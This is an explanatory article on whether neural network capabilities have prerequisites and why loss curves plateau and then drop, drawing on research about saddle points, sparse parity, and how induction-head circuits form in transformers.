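# Prerequisites among neural network capabilities and the forecasting of sudden gains

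## What does it mean for one capability to be a prerequisite of another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by repeatedly correcting them on examples. A capability, or skill, is something the network can do, and researchers measure it by the network's accuracy or error on a defined task, such as adding three-digit numbers. Networks often show no visible progress on a task for a long time and then improve very quickly. One explanation is that the skill depends on other skills, or on internal parts of the network, that have to form first or form together. A prerequisite of a skill is anything the skill depends on in this way.

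This explanation raises the question of whether skills form only after the skills they depend on and, if so, whether knowing the order lets anyone predict a sudden gain. Developers want to know because a training run can cost millions of dollars, and a known order would show whether a run is ahead of schedule or behind it, as Liu, Sun and colleagues point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026). Evaluators want to know because a dangerous ability that appears without warning leaves little time to prepare. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws.

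### Training, checkpoints and circuits

A language model is a network that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and puts out a probability for every token that could come next. Training starts from random weights. A program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that really follow, and computes one number, the loss, which is high when the network gave the true next token a low probability. The program then works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, with w for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

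w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, and a training run repeats this step many thousands of times. The finished model has its abilities because weights that lowered the loss also happened to produce them. Nobody writes these skills into the network, and developers find out what it can do by testing it.

The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Many studies in this field use Pythia, a family of open models whose training runs each have 154 checkpoints, close together at the start and then one every thousand steps up to step 143,000. A researcher can trace how a single skill develops by giving each checkpoint the same test.

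Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which give weight to certain earlier tokens and copy information from them to the current token's position. Between the attention steps, blocks of artificial neurons process the information at each position. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass and ends in a prediction. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network, often a few heads in different layers, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

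### Two meanings of emergence

Researchers call an ability emergent if it was absent or negligible before, but they mean different things by "before". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared finished models of different sizes, each a separate network, and counted an ability as emergent if the smaller models lacked it and the larger ones had it. On an arithmetic test, for instance, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, where the score jumped.

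Emergence can also appear across the checkpoints of a single training run. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on short deductions such as "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal", with distracting premises mixed in. The network guessed at random among the candidate answers for a long time, then abruptly reached 100% accuracy.

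A sudden gain during training can look like a threshold in model size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. They searched each run's checkpoints for the point when the model could first continue a repeated sequence. The ability appeared suddenly and at a different point in each run, on average earlier in larger models. All ten runs acquired it at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the small models still lacked it when training stopped. Someone who saw only the finished models could easily conclude that the ability requires a certain size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) add that runs of the same size can split into clear successes and clear failures. The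 odds of success change continuously with size, but a graph with one run per size can still show a sudden jump.

Most evidence on prerequisites concerns capabilities that emerge during a single training run, because researchers can use checkpoints to compare the same network before and after a part has formed. Two finished models of different sizes differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of one part.

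### Prerequisites by design, by mechanism and by learning

Suppose that Ada Morrow, who was born in Lisbon, composed a song called "Low Tide" (both the composer and the song are invented). Researchers call "What is the birthplace of the composer of 'Low Tide'?" a two-hop question, and they call Ada Morrow, the unstated link between the song and the city, the bridge entity. A model allowed to write out its reasoning (its chain of thought) can write her name first and then use it to find her birthplace. A model that has to answer at once must do both steps inside the network, which is the harder and more revealing case. In what sense is being able to name a song's composer a prerequisite for answering the combined question?

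The prerequisite relation here is by design, since the song question chains two simpler ones. This is a fact about the task and holds before anyone trains a network. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) generalises this with a directed graph without loops, in which each node is one use of a skill and an arrow connects two nodes wherever one use needs the other's output as its input. For the song question, the graph is a chain of two nodes. Liu and colleagues, who built 38 composite tasks by chaining operations such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it, stress that their prerequisite relation describes how the tasks are constructed. They don't claim that a model's internals follow it.

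Naming the composer is a prerequisite by mechanism if the circuit that answers the combined question uses the output of the circuit that names composers. This is a fact about a particular trained network, and establishing it requires intervening on the network's internal activity. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes such an intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity that represented Texas and switched on the activity that represented California, the answer changed to Sacramento. A network that had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin should not respond this way, although the researchers also found such a direct link working alongside the two-step route. Their method gave satisfying insight into only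 about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result shows that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

A network can represent the bridge entity without using it to produce the answer, so *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes two tests. The researchers first trained small classifiers to identify the intermediate entities from the network's internal activity. They then interfered with one intermediate entity at a time to see whether the answer depended on it. They concluded that the models look up the entities one after another, layer by layer.

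Finally, naming composers is a prerequisite by learning if a network that has this skill, or learns it at the same time, needs less data or fewer training steps to master the combined question. Checking this requires comparing training runs. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that the data a model needs to answer without written steps grows exponentially with the number of hops, and that a curriculum that orders training by difficulty significantly reduces that amount. This is roughly what we would expect if answering questions with fewer hops were a prerequisite by learning for answering those with more.

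### Where the three senses come apart

A model can answer the song question correctly without recalling Ada Morrow. If "Low Tide" and Lisbon appear together often enough in the training text, the model can associate them directly, and the composer skill is then a prerequisite by design but not by mechanism. Such shortcuts are common. Pan and colleagues describe work in which models built no internal representation of the bridge entity when questions allowed these shortcuts, and performance fell by nearly a factor of three without the shortcuts.

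A prerequisite by design does not always help with learning either. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about who fictional people were married to and the city where each spouse was born. For 450 of these pairs of facts, the training data also included a question that combined the two. For another 243, it contained only the separate facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test. The models recalled the single facts and could mostly combine them when allowed to write out the middle step, but they scored at chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the loss on the correct answers was about the same as on shuffled ones, so knowing both facts had not brought these models measurably closer to answering the combined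 questions directly.

In the same study, whether models could combine facts depended on how they had learned them. Models did combine two invented facts from the same training document, or an invented fact with one they had learned naturally in their original training.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason. It describes an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The training data included every fact individually, but only some of them as parts of two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new combinations if their second fact had been used in two-hop training, and otherwise stayed near chance. In a one-step question, the lower layers look up the fact and the upper layers only translate the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do the second lookup themselves, starting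 from an internal representation of the bridge entity, and they had never learned to do this for facts that appeared only individually in training.

In the song example, such a network can give Ada Morrow's birthplace when her name is in the text, but not when her name is represented only by activity in the middle layers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers using internal representations of the missing facts, accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. The prerequisite was the ability to look up a fact at the right depth in the network, and testing the single facts does not show whether a network has that ability. This network was small and its world artificial, so the explanation may not fully apply to large models.

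Large models can now do this some of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) still found most models near random guessing on a very simple two-hop task, and only its largest runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of text, showed the first signs of success. But *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on facts they already knew, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without any written reasoning.

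There are also prerequisites by mechanism that nobody designed. The repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues asks only for the next item in a sequence that has started over. The network solved it with one head that looks at the preceding token and another that copies, and needed both. When the researchers transplanted attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it, most of the missing performance appeared. Nothing in the statement of the task mentions looking one token back. (A similar pairing lies behind the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it.)

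A prerequisite by mechanism could also save no training. A network trained only on the combined song question might learn to look up composers along the way, as quickly as it would have learned to from separate composer questions. Its finished circuit would depend on the lookup, but teaching composers first would not have reduced the total training.

### The skills graph

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) give the most exact definition of the learning sense in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, a paper on choosing training data more efficiently. They first define a skill s as a unit of behaviour with an associated body of text, such that training on part of that text improves the model, on average, on the rest. The model has learned the skill when its loss on the held-out text falls to a chosen level.

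Now take two skills, i and j. Write N(j | j) for the amount of data a model needs to learn j when all of it comes from j's own data, and N(j | i, j) for the total it needs when the program samples uniformly from the data of both. The skills graph has an arrow from i to j if

N(j | i, j) ≤ N(j | j)

The condition is stricter than it looks. If the mixed sample has equal amounts of data for i and j, and the data for i doesn't help with j, the model needs about twice as much data in total to learn j. For the total not to rise, examples of i must replace at least half of the examples of j that the model would otherwise need. Chen and colleagues found such cases. In a puzzle where each variable takes its value from the one before, a model learned the third variable in 35.9% fewer steps when it also trained on the first and second, so the prerequisites found in training matched those built into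 the puzzle.

One capability can be a prerequisite of another even when the task does not require it. In three-digit addition, the ones digit of a sum never depends on the tens digits, yet a model learned to produce the ones digit in 32% fewer steps when half of its practice was on the tens digit. If a prerequisite is a capability whose practice speeds up the learning of another, then producing the tens digit is a prerequisite of producing the ones digit, although a designer would not have predicted this from the rules of addition. It is unclear why the practice helps, because the experiment compared training runs and did not examine the model's circuits.

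The number of prerequisites found also depends on how the data is divided into skills. When Chen and colleagues grouped a set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible arrows were present, so almost every skill counted as a prerequisite of almost every other. The figure was only 3.9% for legal texts grouped by source. They set such extremes aside and use the term "ordered skill set" only for graphs that are neither complete nor empty. Even in an ordered skill set, arrows can run both ways between two skills, which is not what people ordinarily mean by a prerequisite.

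An arrow means that i helps with j, not that j requires i. The comparison assumes that a model can learn j from j's data alone, given enough of it. A network may therefore acquire j before i, and seeing that order in a single run does not show that the arrow was wrong.

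## Why does the loss stay flat and then fall suddenly?

In Baherwani and colleagues' repetition task, the network needed one attention head that looks at the preceding token and another that copies. Neither head helps much until the other works, so while both are weak, strengthening either one hardly lowers the loss, and gradient descent changes both very slowly. A short calculation shows that this is enough to produce a loss plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss barely falls, followed by a sudden drop.

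### A model in which the parts multiply

Suppose that a skill needs k components. Give each one a strength x between 0 (absent) and 1 (finished), and measure performance on the skill by the product of all the strengths, so that one missing component is enough to ruin it. The loss is half the squared distance between this product and 1:

L = ½ (1 − x₁x₂⋯xₖ)²

Gradient descent raises each strength at a rate that depends on how steeply the loss falls as that strength rises. For the first of three components, the rate is

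dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁x₂x₃) · x₂x₃

The factor in brackets is the remaining error, which is close to 1 early in training. The rest is the product of the other two strengths. If both are 0.01, the first component grows 10,000 times more slowly than it would if both had reached their final value of 1.

Jermyn and Shlegeris proposed a two-component model of this kind in 2022, and *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) extended it to three components. Their components are vectors (lists of numbers), each of which has to match a target vector. A random vector with many entries is almost at right angles to any given target, so the useful part of each component starts close to zero even when the vector isn't small.

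If all the components start at the same strength, they stay equal, and one equation describes them all:

dx/dt = (1 − xᵏ) xᵏ⁻¹

Here t is training time under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Count the skill as learned when the product reaches one half. Solving the equation gives these learning times:

| Starting strength | One component | Two components | Three components |
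|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 999 |

A fourth component would raise the time in the middle row to about 5,000.

Multiplying components together also changes the shape of the curve. A single component improves fastest at the start and then levels off, so the loss has no early plateau. With three components that start at 0.01, each has doubled to 0.02 after 50 time units, but their product is only 0.000008. The product reaches 0.01 after 95 units, and by then the loss has fallen by just 2%. The product passes one half about four units later and 0.99 within another two.

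Now fix two of the three components at full strength. The equation for the remaining one becomes dx/dt = 1 − x, and the network learns the skill in 0.7 time units instead of 99. Fixing only one component leaves a shorter plateau, of 4.6 units. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated their three vectors: the drop came sooner with one vector fixed, and the curve became a smooth exponential with two fixed. (They went on to fix parts of a real transformer during training, a method they call clamping.)

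A component that is already strong when training on the skill begins has this effect without being fixed artificially, because it doesn't slow learning. If a skill has ten components and the network has already mastered nine of them, the skill behaves almost like one with a single component. This is one way a prerequisite can speed up learning.

In the model, a component has no use outside the combined skill, but in language models it often does. For example, naming the composer of a song lowers the loss on questions that ask only for the composer, so training strengthens this skill even if the network cannot yet find a composer's birthplace. Components with other uses can improve independently, so we should expect the longest plateaus where the parts are useless on their own, as with the two attention heads.

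### Saddle points

When all the strengths are exactly zero, the gradient is also zero, so training would never change them. This is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions, such as raising all the strengths together, would still lower the loss. Near a saddle point the gradient is tiny, so a network that starts there moves away slowly at first and then speeds up.

How long the loss stays flat depends on the shape of the saddle. With two components, the loss surface curves downwards in one direction and the strengths grow exponentially, so dividing the starting strength by ten adds only 2.3 time units to the wait. With three, the surface has no curvature at the saddle because the loss falls only with the cube of the strengths, so dividing the starting strength by ten multiplies the wait by about ten.

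Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the same pattern holds in a broad class of deep networks, where the components are layers. A signal passes through every layer, so several weak layers in a row shrink it to almost nothing. Suppose the first r layers start with weights of a small size ε and the others start at normal size. As ε shrinks, the time needed to leave the saddle doesn't grow if r is 1, grows like log(1/ε) if r is 2, and grows like 1/εʳ⁻² if r is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only a constant factor, just as components that are already strong add no real delay in the product model. They tested the formula on two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. After setting one constant for each r from a single MNIST condition, they closely predicted the escape times in the remaining conditions.

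This result makes a plateau weaker evidence of missing skills. A deep network with small starting weights can sit on a plateau while it learns a single simple relationship, because it has layers. Rawal and DeWeese also show that if the target contains several features and the network has a single output, the features leave the saddle together, so one sudden fall in the loss can reflect progress on several features.

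### From one saddle to the next

Some loss curves have several plateaus, with a drop after each. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain that this happens when training passes close to a series of saddles. At each saddle the network behaves like a smaller network that has learned as much as it can.

A network's size can be counted in units, which are neurons in an ordinary layer, filters in a convolutional layer (common in image recognition), or heads in an attention layer. If the loss of a one-unit network can fall no further, adding a second unit with all its weights at zero doesn't change the output. Changing only the new unit's incoming weights has no effect because its outgoing weights are zero, and changing only its outgoing weights has no effect because the unit produces no signal. The gradient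 is therefore still zero. But the loss could now be lower if the network used both units, so the old resting point has typically become a saddle point.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that such resting points exist for all three kinds of layer, in both shallow and deep networks. They also prove that two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and remain identical, so a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one. A new stage of learning begins when one or a few more units develop different weights.

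These proofs describe the loss surface but don't establish whether training follows such a path. Zhang, Saxe and Latham studied this question in two kinds of two-layer network and found that the staircase had a different cause in each.

In a linear network, each unit multiplies two sets of weights, as in the two-component model. The weights grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly the inputs and outputs correlate in the data. The network learns the strongest correlation first, and the gaps between the correlations determine how long the later plateaus last. When the researchers made all the correlations equal, only the initial plateau remained.

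In linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention in transformers, each head multiplies three sets of weights. Its strength x then grows roughly as dx/dt = x², which strongly favours whichever head starts ahead. By the time a head that started at 0.01 reaches full strength, one that started at 0.009 has only reached about 0.08. Equal correlations shorten the plateaus in the loss but don't remove them.

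This difference implies that adding heads to linear self-attention should shorten the plateaus, because the heads' starting strengths are then closer together, while adding neurons to a linear network should have little effect. Simulations confirmed both predictions. Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, because training stayed farther from the saddles. In a linear network that started with large weights arranged like those of a smaller network, the loss fell at once and then reached a plateau.

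Networks whose neurons use the common tanh function probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general, and networks with large random starting weights generally don't either. The analysis of training also doesn't extend to deep networks, although many of them showed the same staircase in simulations. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) covers part of this gap. It proves that when a deep ReLU network, a very common type, leaves its first saddle by the best route, a single direction stands out more and more in the weights of the deeper layers. The proof doesn't cover later saddles.

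The linear network reliably learns stronger correlations before weaker ones, but learning the weaker ones doesn't depend on having learned the stronger ones. A reliable learning order therefore doesn't by itself show that one capability is a prerequisite for another.

### Hidden progress on a sparse parity

A plateau can also occur when the task has no simpler skills to learn first. In a sparse parity task, for example, a network is given random strings of 50 bits and must predict whether three secretly chosen positions contain an odd number of ones. The task is a single search among 19,600 possible sets of positions, because knowing only two of the three gives no better accuracy than guessing.

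Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on such tasks, with strings of up to 30 bits and up to four hidden positions in their main experiments. Every kind could solve them, and accuracy usually stayed at chance for a long time before rising rapidly. Training did not appear to be a random search, because a random search would sometimes finish almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. The length of a run also depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it happened to see.

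The gradient contains a little information about the answer from the beginning. In the cases that Barak and colleagues could analyse, it is slightly larger for the hidden positions than for the others. Each step adds a little to the right weights, but accuracy stays at chance until those weights are clearly larger than the rest. The researchers tracked this progress by measuring how far the weights had moved from their starting values.

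They also studied an idealised network that multiplies several sums together, one for each hidden position. The gradient of each important weight equals the product of the other important weights, apart from its sign, much as in the product model. They proved that with three or more hidden positions, the network's error stays at or above 49% for almost all of the time before it succeeds, and that this share of the time approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

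So the parts of even a single search can depend on each other, but these parts are weights rather than skills. An accuracy test could not show that a network had found two of the three positions, because its answers would still be no better than guesses. The plateau also depends on the network, since the error fell steadily from the start in networks with 100 or more neurons that raised their input to a power.

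### What transformers do during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, examined the internals of small transformers while their loss was flat. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers. It must copy the first number, then write the sum of each neighbouring pair, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. A transformer with one layer and one attention head can solve this task perfectly.

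The network soon learned to copy the first number, but its other answers remained poor. Within about 50 training steps, it was also repeating itself, with about 80% of its outputs the same as the next one. The vectors that represent different positions came to point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). Neither the repetition nor the similarity between vectors was present before training, so gradient descent produced both.

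Meanwhile, the attention head was improving. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention that went to the numbers needed for each sum. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and it was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely changed.

The researchers tested whether attention was slowing the network's learning by changing its strength during training. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by ten from the start made the network learn faster and reduced the repetition. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made the plateau much longer. In another test, they gave a new network the finished attention pattern and trained only the later layers, and the plateau disappeared. Giving it finished neuron blocks or finished token representations instead made no real difference.

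The role of the near-parallel vectors is less clear, since they could be a side effect of poor attention. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary training with an alternative method on a synthetic task. In several versions of the task, both methods stayed on the plateau for a similar time, even though the vectors did not fully collapse into one direction under ordinary training. The collapse therefore did not determine how long that plateau lasted.

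Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms in real language models. They gave 100 school science questions to early checkpoints of four Pythia models, which had between 14 million and 2.8 billion weights. The average similarity between the vectors was 0.4 to 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps, and many answers just repeated one token. In OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 but only 0.43 at step 600. They tested only the very beginning of training and didn't intervene on attention, so these results don't explain why a particular skill appears suddenly much later.

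In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) use a simple task to suggest why attention is slow to learn. The network receives a sequence of T random vectors and has to apply a fixed transformation to the last one. It must learn both to attend to that vector and to transform it correctly. At first its attention is spread evenly, so the last vector gets only 1/T of it and the transformation improves slowly. Attention receives no useful gradient until the transformation has begun to improve. After that, progress on each part speeds up the other.

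In this model, the plateau's length is roughly proportional to T and to the square root of d. Showing the relevant vector n times in the same sequence shortens the plateau by a factor of n. Zucchet and colleagues found similar trends in a standard two-layer transformer, but the exact relationship changed with the task, the architecture and the training method. Plain gradient descent was much slower than Adam, a widely used variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. The times in the product model therefore can't be used to predict how many steps a real network will need.

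### Interdependent parts or one hard search?

A long plateau followed by a sudden fall in the loss is, by itself, weak evidence for interdependent skills. We would expect this curve if a skill needed several parts that are useless separately, but a single hard search or small starting weights in a deep network also produce it.

A loss curve that falls in several steps is not much better evidence of prerequisites than one with a single sudden drop. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in steps as the network learned one output bit after another. But no output bit depended on any other, and runs with different starting weights learned the bits in different orders.

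When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct input bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once. In another of their tasks, the network had to predict how a row of coloured cells changes according to simple local rules. The plateau normally grew with the length of the row, but with a similar push it lasted only about 100 steps for any length. Finding the right attention pattern was clearly the bottleneck in both tasks. These results don't show that several parts needed each other, because revealing the hidden positions would also end a plateau caused by a single search for them.

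A stronger test is to supply different parts one at a time. In the product model with three equal components, supplying any one of them shortens the plateau without removing it. But in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, a finished attention pattern alone removed the plateau, while the other finished parts they tried barely helped. That suggests one main bottleneck rather than several equal ones.

*Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) describes a clearer case of dependence between parts. The features in the first layer of a deep network kept improving while the loss stayed flat, because the later layers were changing too slowly to use them. Freezing the later layers mid-run stopped the loss from falling, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall. The first layer kept improving in both cases. A single trainable layer removed the plateau if it came directly after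 the first layer, but not if it was next to the output.

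## Does the induction circuit form part by part?

The induction circuit is a good test of whether parts form in sequence, because researchers know what its parts are and have supplied them to networks one at a time. The circuit lets a transformer continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If "Ada Morrow" occurs early in an article, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict "Morrow" after the next "Ada", even if the training data never contained the name.

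### How the circuit works

An attention head computes three lists of numbers from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. How much a position attends to an earlier one depends on how well its query matches the earlier position's key. The head then copies over the values of the positions that match best.

Take the sequence "low tide rises low tide". The token after "tide" was "rises" last time, so a network that continues the pattern should predict "rises". First, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it, and adds the identity of that token to the current position's vector:

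| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | low | tide | rises | low | tide |
| Added by the previous-token head | (none) | low | tide | rises | low |

Then an induction head in a later layer matches the two positions. Its query at position 5 comes from the token "tide", and its key at position 3 comes from the added information that the previous token was "tide". The two match, so the head attends to position 3 and copies "rises" to the output. Because the match doesn't depend on what the words mean, researchers look for induction heads by giving a network a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measure how much each head attends to the token that followed the current token the first time.

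A standard transformer with one attention layer can't form this circuit. In the first layer, the vector at position 3 contains only "rises" and its position, so the query can't match it to "tide".

### The jump in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed the circuit through the training of 34 transformers. It measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, as the difference between the loss at the 50th token of a passage and the loss at the 500th. Between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in models with more than one layer, then stayed the same for the rest of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

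Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets the value of s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This lets a single head match on the preceding token without relying on an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models gained the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models gained it earlier in training than usual.

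The smeared key replaces the previous-token head, so the experiment supplies one part of the circuit. It shows that one-layer models had lacked information about preceding tokens, and that having this information from the start makes the jump happen earlier. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models also removed almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their largest models, where the evidence is mostly that induction heads and in-context learning develop at the same time.

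### Supplying the parts one at a time

Singh and colleagues studied the circuit's parts in much more detail. They trained transformers with two attention layers and no neuron blocks on a simple matching task. Each sequence contains two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another picture of one of the two characters. The model has to give that character's label, so the correct answer for A 0 B 1 A is 0. The labels come from a set of five and change at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising which label belongs to which character doesn't help.

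The network soon reached 50% accuracy and stayed there. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so it had learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, but not to tell which was right. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also handled characters and pairs of labels that were not in its training data.

The researchers divided the circuit's work into five computations:

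1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The same head copies that token's identity into the current position's vector.
3. A second-layer head reads its query, key and value from the right parts of these vectors.
4. The second-layer head matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

They then used clamping to fix some of these computations in their finished form from the first training step, while the network learned the others. They used only one second-layer head to keep the case simple.

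| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention (1) | The rest (2–5) | Much the same |
| Whole first-layer computation (1, 2) | Reading, matching and copying (3–5) | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying (5, and reading the value) | The whole match operation | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
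| First layer and copying | Matching in the second layer | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Whole match operation (1, 2, 4, and reading the query and key) | Copying | Smooth exponential |

The pattern resembles the product model with three components, where fixing one component shortens the plateau and fixing two removes it. Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact: one in the first layer copies the previous token, one in the second layer does the matching, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly concentrated on matching and treated copying the label as easy.

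Supplying the previous-token attention pattern alone changed little. The pattern is of little use until the first layer also passes on the identity of the token it attends to and the second layer can read it. Clamping the whole first layer gave the network more help. It kept information about the preceding token separate from information about the current one, whereas a normal network has to store both in the same vector. A sudden transition still occurred, which is good evidence that the second layer's own parts delay each other's development.

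The researchers clamped activity rather than weights because parts from different networks often don't work together. When they put the trained first-layer weights of one network into another, the second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. A first layer can encode the previous token's identity in many different ways, and the second layer has to learn to read whichever encoding it receives.

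The researchers also measured copying at each checkpoint of a normal run by replacing the network's matching with perfect matching and recording the loss. Copying appeared to improve suddenly. But when they clamped matching to be perfect throughout training, the network learned to copy quickly and smoothly. So copying looked sudden in the normal run because it was delayed until the rest of the circuit formed, and someone who saw only the checkpoints could have wrongly concluded that copying had hidden components of its own.

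However, the network could start learning to copy before matching was finished, because even imperfect matching helped. In another set of runs, the researchers fixed the matching at intermediate quality, for example with 70% of attention on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one. As they lowered the quality towards an even split, the smooth curve first fell more slowly and then turned into the usual plateau and sudden fall.

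### More characters or more labels

The three subcircuits respond differently to the training data. When Singh and colleagues increased either the number of characters or the number of labels, the sudden fall in the loss came later. The two delays look alike on the loss curve, and clamping only the first layer doesn't distinguish them.

Clamping two subcircuits at a time does reveal differences in how they are learned. With more characters, the network took longer to learn matching, presumably because it had to tell more pictures apart, but copying did not take longer. More labels made copying much harder to learn without making matching much harder. The full circuit needs both, so a delay in either delays the whole circuit.

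Because each subcircuit trains much faster alone than the whole network does, a developer might be able to find out which part will delay a skill without waiting for the plateau to end. The researchers isolated subcircuits only on a small artificial task, though, and they knew in advance which parts to clamp.

### Many heads for each part

All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour when they were trained together, so the standard description of one previous-token head and one induction head is too simple even for this small network. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven together reached about 98% without it. A network trained with any single second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly, so the extra heads helped during training even though the finished network didn't need them.

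Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. One of them supplied information to three induction heads, and two of the induction heads could draw on more than one previous-token head. Removing a single previous-token head therefore often had little effect, and a researcher who tried only that might conclude that the induction heads didn't depend on it. An induction head needs information about the previous token, which can come from more than one head.

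The five remaining first-layer heads also mattered. When Singh and colleagues removed these heads' output but kept the second layer's attention patterns unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. The same test on the three previous-token heads left accuracy at 99.85%. The five heads were evidently helping to copy the labels. This probably explains why learning slowed severely when the researchers forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token, since that took away heads that would otherwise have helped with copying.

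The order in which heads appeared also depended on which other heads were present. The second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when each head trained alone. The researchers found evidence both for and against the idea that later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a different small model in which two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart.

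### Mutual dependence, with a preferred order

These experiments suggest that the parts of the induction circuit grow together, because each part makes the others more useful and even a half-finished part helps somewhat. They do not seem to form in a strict sequence, in which the network would finish the previous-token head, then learn to match, then learn to copy.

The parts can still form in a typical order, which may be the opposite of the one the circuit diagram suggests. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar task, in which N item-label pairs are followed by one of the items. It proved that, under its assumptions, only 19 numbers change during training, however large the network is. In simulations, just three of these made up the finished circuit: the strengths of previous-token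 attention, matching and copying. Training only these three gave nearly the same result, slightly faster.

All three strengths start at zero. In the product model they would stay at zero, but here the network can begin with copying. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the sequence, so its output is an average of everything in the sequence, including the correct label. Copying this average to the answer is slightly better than copying nothing, so the strength of copying starts to grow.

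Once the network copies, better matching lowers the loss. The second layer can start to match before the first layer has learned anything, because the untrained first layer also averages over earlier positions. Each label directly follows its item, so the average at that label contains a faint trace of that item, which is stronger than the trace at any later label. Previous-token attention develops last, and it develops quickly because the rest of the circuit can already use it.

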